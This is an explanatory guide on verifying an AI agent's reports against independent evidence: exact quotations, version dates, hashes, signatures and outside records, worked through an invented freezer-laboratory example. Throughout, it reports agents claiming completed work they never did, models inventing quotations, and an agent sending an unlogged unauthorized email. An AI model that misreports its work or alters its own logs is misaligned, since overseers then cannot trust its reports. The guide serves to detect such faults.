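# How to check an AI system's results with quotations, version dates, hashes, timestamps and sensor readings

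## What makes evidence about an AI's result independent

An AI agent combines a language model, a program that produces text, with software that lets the model search the web, run code, edit files or send messages. A person gives the agent a task and receives a written report on what it found and did. Because the agent writes this report itself, the report alone cannot establish whether the agent read a document, analysed a file or changed something in the world. Checking these things requires evidence from outside the report, such as an exact quotation that can be found in the source, the date of a document's version, a hash (a short fingerprint of a file), a timestamp from an outside service, a signed record of the agent's actions, or a reading from a physical instrument.

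Reports often come without such evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out scientific research and examined a small sample of 24 working ones. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records of a run) that an outsider needs to reproduce a result.

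### An invented laboratory report

The following example is invented. A laboratory keeps samples in a freezer and has an AI agent look after the storage rules and the temperature data. One morning the agent delivers a report with five statements:

- (a) The storage guideline in force on 3 March 2026 requires laboratories to keep samples "at or below −70 °C".
- (b) The agent analysed the published file readings.csv, which has 12,480 rows.
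- (c) The agent fixed its analysis plan before it saw the data.
- (d) The agent emailed the summary to three people.
- (e) The freezer stayed at −80 °C all night.

A claim is one statement in an AI system's report that can be true or false by itself, so some of these five statements need to be split further. Statement (b) contains one claim about the file and another about the agent. A user who opens readings.csv and counts 12,480 rows has confirmed the row count, but not that the agent analysed anything. Statement (d) contains three claims, one per recipient, and two of them can be true while the third is false.

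An evidence item is whatever someone offers to support a claim, such as a quotation, date, hash, timestamp, record or reading. It is useful only if the user can find it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, an automatic checker of agents' work that applies this rule. One component proposes claims about a run and cites where the evidence for each should be. A separate component opens that location and compares what is there with the claim. In the paper's worked example, SAURON rejects the claim that an agent emailed a report, because it can't retrieve anything from the cited location.

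### How an agent works

An agent's language model only writes text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." When a task needs an action, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. For statement (d), the request would name an email tool, an address and the text of the message. Software outside the model reads the request, sends the message to a mail server and returns a result to the model as more text. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for its own models. The surrounding software, which engineers often call a harness, usually runs on the agent operator's computers, though Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers.

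In OpenAI's documentation, the result of a tool call comes back as a string in whatever format the developer chose, and one sample answer ends with the model's remark that it has "sent that email to Bob". The model produces that sentence as it produces any other, by continuing the text in front of it. Normally that text includes a result from the email tool, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees it. Even without intending to deceive, the model can write the same sentence after making no tool call, after a call that returned an error, or after the software returned "ok" for a message that the mail server then dropped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found misleading final responses in 80.4% of the file reviews that agents had left incomplete.

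### Five questions behind one claim

Checking a claim sounds like a single job. It can involve up to five questions, and they need different evidence.

The first question is whether the source exists, because a model can make up a guideline's title and wording, just as models have made up court rulings that lawyers then quoted in filings. The second is whether two objects are the same, since the readings.csv on the publisher's website and the readings.csv on the agent's disk can have different content. The third is when the object existed, because a guideline that sets −70 °C today may have set another limit on 3 March. The fourth is whether its content gives sufficient reason to accept the claim. The words "at or below −70 °C" may be in a paragraph about a type of sample that the laboratory does not keep. The fifth is whether the action had its effect, since an email can leave the agent's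 computer and bounce.

Short names for these are existence, identity, time, support and effect. Each evidence item for the laboratory's report answers one or two of them.

| Statement | Evidence item | What it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The quoted words, which the user finds in a copy of the guideline | Existence | Time: was this version in force on 3 March 2026? Support: does the passage apply to these samples? |
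| (a) | A dated copy of the guideline in a web archive | Existence and time | Support |
| (b) | A hash of the agent's file that equals the publisher's hash | Identity | Effect: did the agent run any analysis on the file? |
| (c) | An outside service's timestamp on the plan | Time | Support: had the agent already seen the data by then? |
| (d) | A delivery record on the recipients' mail server | Effect and time | Identity: was the attachment the summary? |
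| (e) | Temperature readings from the whole night | Time and support | Identity: was the probe in this freezer? |

Experiments show that automatic checkers perform worse when they rely on one type of evidence. Sanayei and colleagues distinguish the trace, which records the agent's steps, from the final state of the files and accounts it worked on. In one of their examples, an agent looked up a customer's spending and saved a report with a different total. A checker can find this error only by comparing the figure retrieved in the trace with the figure saved in the final state. When they restricted the automatic checker SAURON to the final state, its F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that both misses and false alarms lower) fell from 0.96 to about 0.81.

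The trace alone has the opposite weakness. The same researchers tested cases in which an agent's action silently changed nothing. Two rival checkers with access to the full trace flagged sound runs more often than faulty ones. SAURON, which compares trace and state, told the two apart every time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents the behaviour behind such cases in a simulated suite of personal apps, where agents read the stored data, modified none of it and then claimed completion. A record of such a run can contain many genuine tool calls and still give no reason to think the job was done.

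### Who could have produced or altered it

Evidence is independent if the system being checked could not have produced or altered it alone, and the user can test it without the system's help. Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

Evidence about an AI's result can come from four parties. The model can write any text. The operator's software carries out the tool calls and usually keeps the logs. The other party to the transaction, such as the person who receives an email, holds its own record. The fourth is an outside body with no part in the matter, such as a web archive or a timestamping service. For each piece of evidence, the user asks which of these parties could have made or changed it without the others.

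As a first example, the agent's report might back statement (d) with the line "09:14, summary sent to three recipients, status OK". The model could have typed this line without sending anything, so it only restates the claim in the format of a log entry.

The log that the agent's software writes is better evidence than the model's own account, because the software makes an entry when it carries out a tool call, whatever the model later writes about it. A user can check the log to catch a model that reports an email it never tried to send. But the log still comes from inside the system, because the user is checking the model and its software together. If the agent has a command line on the same machine, the model may even be able to edit the log.

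Such logs can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, exactly as its developers released it. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, records lacked tool calls on 19 of 28 runs with one model, and every record looked complete. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that runs the agent. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log that the software itself writes.

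Finally, suppose the user telephones the three recipients, or has their mail administrator look for the message. The agent can produce a genuine delivery record only by getting a message delivered, as it claims to have done, and the user can check the record without going through the agent. This evidence therefore passes both parts of the test. It would fail if the agent could also access the recipients' mailboxes, as it might with a shared laboratory inbox.

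Dai and colleagues found that checking an agent's log against an outside record exposed alterations far more reliably than reading the log alone. They altered 115 records in one place each and gave the originals and the altered copies to AI examiners and human annotators. The AI examiner that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the clean records. Human annotators, by majority of three, caught 37%. The researchers had kept only alterations that a strong model could not pick out in a side-by-side comparison, so readers would presumably catch more of the clumsy fabrications. On a separate set of runs, the researchers compared records with a second account that they kept outside the agent's software. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records.

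Independence can be graded. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest party whose tampering it would reveal. The agent's own account gets 0. Logs get 1 if the provider can edit them but the agent cannot. Signed records get 2 if an outside witness has also registered them, since later changes would show. Records get 3 if they come from protected hardware that lets outsiders check which program was running, which makes it hard even for the provider to write false records from the start. An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that the auditor's opinion depends on.

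How independent the evidence must be depends on whom the user has reason to doubt. A laboratory manager who trusts the laboratory's computing staff, and worries only that the model has made something up, may reasonably rely on the log kept by the laboratory's software. A journal editor who is unsure about the laboratory cannot rely on that log, because the laboratory operates the software.

### Hashes and signatures

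Two tools from cryptography help with these checks. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called a hash, from a file of any length. Anyone who applies the same function to the same file gets the same hash. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies a family of such functions. According to NIST, any change to the input will very probably change the hash, and finding two different inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible. A user can therefore compare two copies of readings.csv by comparing their hashes.

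To sign messages digitally, a signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that only the holder of the private key can compute the signature, usually from a hash of the message, and that anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows whose key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. It is reliable evidence of who signed only if the private key has stayed secret, because anyone who obtains that key can produce valid signatures.

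A user who receives a signed record should ask who holds the signing key. If the agent's software holds it, the software can sign anything the model writes, so the signature doesn't make the record more independent. But if the recipients' mail server signs a delivery notice with a key the agent has never had, the agent could withhold the notice but could not forge it. The user can then accept the notice even when the agent supplies it.

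### Unchanged is not the same as true

Hashes and signatures are evidence of integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an item since it was hashed or signed, but they are not evidence that the item was true to begin with. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the difference on aider, another coding agent. They gave its software a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Then they made the software write false entries as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

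Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and changes. According to C2PA (2025), the coalition behind them, they show that the recorded information is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a list of trusted signers, but not whether it is true.

A log can also mislead by omission, even when every entry is true. In a case that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway, the server that all such emails must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. No signature could have closed that gap, because two different histories can produce identical agent logs. In one, the agent sent only emails *a* and *b*, both with permission. In the other, it also sent *c* without permission and did not log it. A checker who has only the log must reach the same verdict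 on both histories, so the verdict "every email had permission" would be wrong in the second. The laboratory therefore cannot establish from the agent's log alone, however well protected, that the summary went to only three people.

A file can also be incomplete without any sign of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of such a reading is correct, and anyone could sign it, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the file. If the agent's download of readings.csv broke off early, the agent's own hash would not reveal the problem. Comparing it with the publisher's hash would, so the comparison value has to come from the publisher.

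Evidence can also be true without any technical protection. If the laboratory manager phones the recipient, who confirms that the summary arrived, that is better evidence for that part of statement (d) than a signed log from the agent. Integrity adds protection against anyone quietly revising the record after someone has challenged it.

The word "verified" conveys little by itself, because so much depends on who wrote an item and who checked it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses the word also name the validator, the source of the evidence, how separate the validator was from the actor, and where checking stopped. Where full independence is impossible, the note should include what the validator and actor have in common, since two items from one recorder (the software or device that writes a record) can share the same error. For statement (d), a usable note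 might read: "The manager telephoned all three recipients. Each had the email. Nobody compared the attachment with the summary."

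## Exact quotations: finding the passage and testing whether it supports the claim

An exact quotation is easy to check, because anyone who has the source can search it for the words. Finding them in a copy that did not come from the agent confirms that the quotation exists. Checking whether it supports the claim takes more reading, and studies from 2026 found that most current models misquote much less often than they give quotations that don't support their claims.

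### Checking statement (a) step by step

Statement (a) in the laboratory's report is that the storage guideline in force on 3 March 2026 requires laboratories to keep samples "at or below −70 °C". The laboratory manager first gets the guideline from the publisher's website without the agent's help, because a link from the agent may lead to a different document or to none, and text the agent pasted into its report may repeat the report's mistakes. The manager has to check the guideline's dates to know whether this version applied on 3 March, since the quotation doesn't show that.

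The manager then searches the document for the quoted words. The search can fail even if the agent didn't make them up, for example if the agent typed a true minus sign where the guideline has a hyphen, or if the line breaks between the number and "°C". Searching for a short piece without symbols, such as "or below", avoids most of these problems. In a scanned document, a text search may find nothing, and the manager has to read the pages.

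Suppose the search succeeds, and the guideline (as invented as the laboratory) has this passage under the heading "Plasma":

> Laboratories must keep samples at or below −70 °C. They may keep samples at −20 °C if they will analyse them within 30 days.

The agent's quotation matches the source exactly, but the next sentence gives an exception, and the heading limits both sentences to plasma. The five quoted words include neither the exception nor the limit, so the manager needs to read at least the whole paragraph, its heading and any footnotes.

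The last step is to divide the claim into parts and look for words that support each one.

| Part of the claim | What the guideline has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "requires" | "must" | Supported |
| "laboratories" | "Laboratories" | Supported |
| "samples" | "samples", under the heading "Plasma" | Too broad |
| "at or below −70 °C" | The same words, then an exception | Supported only for samples that wait longer than 30 days |
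| "in force on 3 March 2026" | Nothing in this passage | Open |

The claim would be accurate if it said that laboratories must keep plasma at or below −70 °C unless they will analyse it within 30 days. If this freezer holds only plasma for long-term storage, the correction changes nothing in practice. If it also holds tissue, the manager has to look elsewhere in the guideline, because the passage gives no rule for tissue.

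### How closely the words must match

A program can search for a quotation, but someone has to decide how much the quotation may differ from the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades of match in a study of medical answers: exact, normalized and with an ellipsis. Some other systems use fuzzy matching, which accepts a quotation if enough of its words match.

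| Match | What may differ from the source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | A genuine quotation fails because of a line break or a curly quotation mark |
| Normalized | Capitals, spacing, types of dash and quotation mark, reference markers | Little, if the rules leave words, numbers and minus signs alone |
| With ellipsis | Whatever the "…" replaces | The gap can hide a "not" or an exception |
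| Fuzzy | A set share of the words | The quotation can lose a "not" or change a number |

Before comparing the texts, the program normalizes them to remove differences that do not matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' version converts capitals to lowercase, curly quotation marks and the various dashes to plain ones, and any run of spaces or line breaks to a single space. It also deletes reference markers, bullets and table markup. None of these steps can remove a "not", but "normalized" can also describe much rougher treatment, so anyone who reports a normalized match should state the rules.

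For a quotation with an ellipsis, their program searches for each piece separately and checks that the pieces occur in the original order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. Any text can lie between them. For example, if a guideline contains the sentence "Laboratory staff must not return a thawed sample to the freezer," the quotation "Laboratory staff must … return a thawed sample to the freezer" passes even though it reverses the meaning. Users should therefore check what every ellipsis replaces.

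Fuzzy matching lets the same error through without an ellipsis. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OPENNOVELTY*, describe a system that assesses how new the ideas in research papers are. It has produced public reports on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. To check a quotation, the system compares stretches of at least 20 characters, which the paper calls anchors, with the source. An anchor counts as a hit if at least 60% of it matches. The system then computes a score:

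confidence = 0.7 × (average match of the hits) + 0.3 × (share of anchors that are hits)

It halves the score if the matching stretches lie too far apart, and accepts the quotation if the result exceeds 0.6.

A quotation that drops the "not" from the sentence about thawed samples is false, but its ten words all occur in the same order among the source's eleven. The paper measures similarity as twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts, so the similarity here is 2 × 10 / 21, or 0.95. If the sentence forms one anchor, the score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.97, far above the threshold. Changing −70 to −20 in "Laboratories must keep samples at or below −70 °C" gives a score of 0.92.

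By this formula, a quotation that forms a single anchor passes once 60% of its words match, even if the rest are wrong, because its score is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72. The system also strips punctuation from the ends of each word before comparing them, which would turn a "-70" typed with a hyphen into "70".

Loose matching works well for locating a passage, since text extracted from PDF files often contains broken words and stray characters. Before anyone accepts the quotation, a person or a stricter program should check that its numbers, units and negations match the source exactly. The simplest safeguard is to show the reader the source's wording instead of the model's.

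How often excerpts fail to match the source, and why, depends heavily on the model. In *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), six models answered 67 veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles and the line numbers where each excerpt should appear. On those lines, 93.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched character for character, compared with 41.5% for Mistral Small 4, a smaller model. GPT-5.4's rate was 80.2%, largely because it often shortened passages with ellipses. Allowing for these raised its rate to 92.6%.

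An AI classifier then sorted the remaining failures into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. About 3% of GPT-5.4's excerpts were paraphrases and under 1% were fabrications. For Mistral Small 4, the shares were about 23% and more than 14%. The classifier agreed with human labels on 89% of 100 hand-checked examples, so it cannot reliably distinguish a fabrication rate of 0.2% from one of 0.7%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for classifier error to explain.

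If a user can't find a strong model's quotation in the source, the cause is probably a formatting difference or a paraphrase. Even a faithful paraphrase is a defect, because text in quotation marks should be the source's exact words, and the user needs those words to find the passage.

### Real court decisions with invented words

The best-documented cases of invented quotations involve lawyers, because judges look up what lawyers quote and record what they find. In July 2025 a lawyer in *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a shipping dispute in New York, had an AI program outline an argument about maritime liens. The outline cited court decisions and included quotations attributed to them. The lawyer confirmed in LexisNexis, a legal database, that the decisions were real and relevant, but did not compare the quoted words with the text and so missed that the AI program had made up two of the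 quotations.

The lawyers' original check established that the sources existed and dealt with the right subject. But according to their own account, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder*, nobody checked the quoted words in more than eleven rounds of revision. They apologised and adopted a rule that attorneys must check every quotation against an official source, and the judge took no further action.

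In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already found other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the brief, to correct the errors, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay a $1,000 fine and take a course on using AI. Because the corrections came from the same system as the errors, they gave the lawyer no independent evidence that the new version was correct.

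Such quotations are hard to spot by reading alone because they suit their supposed source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a court filing. The filing cites a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, and attributes to it the words "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The cited decision does not contain that sentence, though the idea fits the principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss.

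Judges have made the same mistake. A Mississippi court issued an order with invented excerpts of legislation, a nonexistent appeal decision and statements from people who do not exist. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool but described the errors as "clerical", according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In October 2026 the appeals court disagreed and moved the case to another judge.

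*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions which found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up. It contained 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. A press count earlier that year was 1,600. Charlotin includes a few decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and does not try to track every fake citation in court filings. The total shows how often courts noticed and wrote about the problem, so the number of bad filings must be higher.

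False quotations made up 20% of the 3,609 errors in an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports. Nonexistent cases made up 53% and misdescribed real cases 26%. A database lookup catches the nonexistent cases. The other errors, almost half of the total, involve real decisions, and a checker has to read the decision to find them.

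### Genuine quotations that cover only part of a claim

The medical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how much a genuine quotation helps the reader check a claim. An AI model wrote 222 questions that could be answered from four clinical guidelines, three on heart disease and its risk factors and one on diabetes. Fourteen models then answered the questions. For each question, they all received the same guideline sections, so none could gain an advantage by searching better. Each answer had to be two or three short sentences, with a word-for-word quotation attached to every clinical claim.

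A program first checked whether each claim had a citation and whether the quotation occurred in the cited section. An AI judge then saw only the question, the claim and the quotation, and decided whether the quotation supported all, part or none of the claim, or contradicted it. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check. The last column counts claims that failed at first but passed after a second search for quotations.

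| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Has at least partial support | Has full support | After a second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
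| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Many of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims failed the early checks because the model left out citations or misquoted. Few of the larger models' claims failed before the judge checked for full support. Of Claude Opus 5's 645 claims with a genuine quotation, the judge rated 244 as fully supported, 399 as partially supported, two as unsupported and none as contradicted by the quotation.

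In most of these partial cases, the model had added a detail that wasn't in the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent preeclampsia. Its quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A reader who recognised the rest could easily assume the week was there too. Less often, models turned a "should" into a "must" or stretched a rule to a wider group of patients. The agent in the laboratory made that last error when it referred to plasma as "samples".

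Long sentences explain part of the difference between models, since every extra detail needs its own support. More than half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with fewer than a third of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 also did better among claims of similar length. Its quotations fully supported 81% of its claims under 25 words, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.

The instructions also affected the results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues first asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's rate of full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 88.2%. A user can make the same request of an agent. Results also varied between runs. Claude Opus 5 reached about 43% in two repeats with the original instructions, so the 37.1% was somewhat low by chance.

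Most of the missing evidence was in the sections that the models had received. In a second search, an AI model looked there for words supporting the missing detail, and a program confirmed that the quoted words were genuine. This search found support for 316 of the 345 partly supported claims in which Claude Opus 5 had added a detail, and raised its total from 37.1% to 85.1%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because only the searching model judged whether the new passage filled the gap. Even so, partial support is a reason to read more of the same section before rejecting a claim. In the aspirin example, the user would look for "12 weeks".

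### When the citation is only a link

Many AI reports link to a web page without quoting it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions from a set of 130, extracted the cited sentences from their reports and opened the cited pages. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an AI judge found that 81 to 96% of citations led to a page on the right topic. It found the sentence's facts on the page less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

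More searching lowered the rate of factual support. When the researchers raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. The researchers' explanation is that models attribute facts to the wrong source when they have many sources to combine.

The judge failed a sentence if the page contradicted it, did not mention the fact or left the fact uncertain, so a sentence that failed this test may still be true. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If models that search more write longer passages for each citation, this rule could explain some of the decline. Even so, a working link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence for any particular number in the sentence, and the user still has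 to find the relevant passage.

### Using another AI system as the checker

A user with hundreds of citations may want to give the whole comparison to a second AI system. Verma tested how well this works in law by taking real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs and introducing errors into some of them. Verma replaced the original with a citation to an unrelated decision in the easy cases and changed only the page number in the hard ones. Each model then received the legal passage and the text at the cited place, and had to determine whether that text supported the passage.

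The models caught 93 to 100% of the wrong decisions, but only 37 to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83% of those in briefs. In one example, the passage quoted a decision as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page given to the model was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar. It appears to have relied on the page coming from the right case.

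When GPT-5 accepted the wrong page for a passage that contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught these errors without any judgement about the law.

Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to check for the quoted words and not just a shared topic. Every model then caught more of the wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions. But the models also raised more false alarms, rejecting citations that were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of wrong pages, up from 59%, while its false alarms rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its false alarms at 5% but still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

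The hard cases are a severe test, but not quite of what most users care about. Only the page number was wrong, so the supporting passage was normally still on another page of the same decision. If an agent cites page 12 for a storage rule and a laboratory manager finds it on page 14, the page reference is wrong but the claim may be sound. Still, the results show that a model can report finding words on a page that does not contain them, which is a serious fault in a checker.

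The same caution applies to the studies, because AI judges produced most of their figures for support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared their judge with two human raters, both co-authors, on 70 claims. The raters agreed with the judge in 91% and 89% of cases, and in every disagreement the human rater found more support than the judge did. In the study by Kartáč and colleagues, however, veterinary experts were generally stricter than the AI judges. Readers therefore can't apply a simple correction to the figures.

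The results also depend on which model acts as the judge. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4 Flash with Grok 4.3 as the judge, the share of quoted claims rated fully supported fell from 38% to 30% for Claude Opus 5 and from 77% to 64% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 stayed far ahead with every judge they tried, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single percentage.

For everyday checking, a plain text search should check whether the quoted words are in the source. An AI system can then point out claims that seem to go beyond their quotations, and a person can read the passages behind the most important claims.

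### Quotations that software copies

A model can misquote documents even when it has been given them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still made things up 17 to 33% of the time. Some developers therefore no longer let the model generate the wording of quotations.

In one design, the model supplies only a position in a document, such as the 18 characters starting at position 4,210, and software copies whatever text is there. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic offers a citation feature of this type for its models, which returns references to exact character positions in the source.

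Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, restricted what a language model could write during a quotation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. During a quotation, their software removed every candidate that would depart from the cited document's wording. If the guideline contains "at or below" only once, followed by "−70", a model quoting "at or below" cannot continue with "−20".

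They also tried a less strict method, in which the model writes the quotation freely and software replaces it with the most similar passage in the cited document, provided the two share at least 70% of their distinct words. This would restore the missing "not" in the false quotation about thawed samples, which has 10 of its source's 11 words. The model's claim would not change, however, so it would contradict the corrected quotation. The correction would therefore help only readers who compare the claim with the quotation, rather than taking the quotation marks as proof.

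With both methods, the models could still choose the wrong passage. Yeginbergen and colleagues scored the choices from 0 to 100 against passages that people or another AI model had marked as the right evidence. Under the strict method, Qwen3-8B scored 43 for finding the right documents and 17 for finding the right passages on a set of biomedical questions. On general-knowledge questions, it scored 75 for documents and 55 for passages. These scores may be too low where a different passage would have worked equally well, and the researchers tested only two small open models. Larger models probably choose better, but the copying software doesn't improve their choices.

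Such software guarantees only that the quoted words occur in the document it received, which could be an outdated guideline or an incomplete download. The user also has to trust that the operator's software works as described, unless they take a few seconds to search for the words in their own copy.

### What a genuine quotation can leave out

Finding the quoted words in the guideline does not show that the agent read it. The agent may have seen them in a search engine's preview or on another website that quotes them, or the model may have reproduced them from its training data. An agent that opened the document may have stopped at the first useful paragraph. Yeginbergen and colleagues gave their models five relevant documents for each biomedical question, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two. Those quotations could all be genuine and still leave out relevant information from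 the other three documents. A record of the agent's tool calls can show which documents it fetched, but not how closely the model read them.

Selective quotation is harder to detect because everything the user can see is correct. It can be unintentional, since a model that drafts a claim and then looks for words to support it will tend to find words that agree. The user can counter this by searching for evidence against the claim. For statement (a), that means searching the guideline for other temperatures and for words such as "unless", "except" and "may". A search for "20 °C" finds the 30-day exception. With a long document or many sources, the user can ask the agent for the strongest passage against its claim and check that quotation in the same way. If the agent reports that there is no such passage, that report is itself an unverified claim.

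The source may also be wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a fully supported medical claim can still be incorrect, for instance because the guideline it relies on is out of date. The −70 °C limit in the storage guideline might be based on a faulty experiment. The manager would still find the quotation, and every part of the corrected claim would still agree with the passage.

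## Version dates: establishing which version of a source was used

The laboratory manager has found the quoted words on the publisher's website but does not know whether that version of the guideline was in force on 3 March 2026. Publishers often change a page without changing its address, so the manager has to find out which version applied that day and then get its text.

Suppose the publisher revised the guideline on 1 March 2026, and the revision took effect on 1 April. The website has shown the revised text since 1 March, so the manager has found the quotation in a version that did not yet apply on 3 March. An agent could make this mistake even if it picked the newest version published before 3 March.

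### Six dates that reports confuse

A reference such as "storage guideline, March 2026" could give any of several dates, and different parties set them.

| Date | Who sets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The publisher | It may belong to the first version and not to the text now on the page |
| Last modified | The publisher's web server or editing software | A new menu can change the date while the text stays the same |
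| In force | The body that issues the rule | It may appear only in a separate notice, and a later decision can postpone it |
| Retrieved | The agent or its software | The model may make it up, or the software may return an older stored copy |
| Captured | A web archive | It applies to the main page, while images on the page can come from other times |
| Training cutoff | The model's developer | The training data also contain much older versions of many pages |

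A page can carry several of these dates. Euronews' *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026) has six date fields in its hidden code, with names such as "published", "created", "available" and "updated". All six show the same minute on 1 May 2026. If a publisher has revised a page, the dates could differ, and a program that looks for "the date" might pick any of them.

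A retrieval date shows at most that the agent's software received something from that address. Web servers answer each request with a status code, and 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched thousands of pages with a simple program of the kind many agents use. About a fifth of the replies with code 200 lacked the page's main content and instead contained a test for robots, an error message or an empty frame that needed more code to fill it. An agent's log can therefore record a successful visit to the guideline on 3 March even though the agent never received the text.

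The training cutoff is the date after which the developer added no more text to the model's training data. It matters if the agent answered from memory. If the cutoff is in January 2026, the training data cannot include a revision made on 1 March 2026. The model may not reproduce the January 2026 version either, since its training data probably include copies from many earlier years.

### Identifiers that fix a version

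Some identifiers point to exactly one text, and others only give a hint. From strongest to weakest, the common ones are:

1. **A revision number or permanent link.** Wikipedia gives every saved version of an article its own number and address, so two people who open that address get the same wording. Images are less certain. According to *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014), the software behind Wikipedia displayed old revisions with the current versions of their images.
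2. **A dated release.** The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, publishes versions of its documents at addresses that contain a date. "Version 5, 1 March 2026" does the same job for a guideline. It is weaker than a revision number because a publisher can correct a typing error, or a number, and leave the label alone.
3. **The Last-Modified header.** A web server can send this line along with a page to give the time of the last change. Readers don't normally see it, but a browser's developer tools display it. It covers the whole file and does not identify the change. Pages that a server assembles on request often lack it, as Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014) note in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*.
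4. **A date printed on the page.** Someone may have typed it years ago and forgotten it, or the site's template may insert today's date on every visit.

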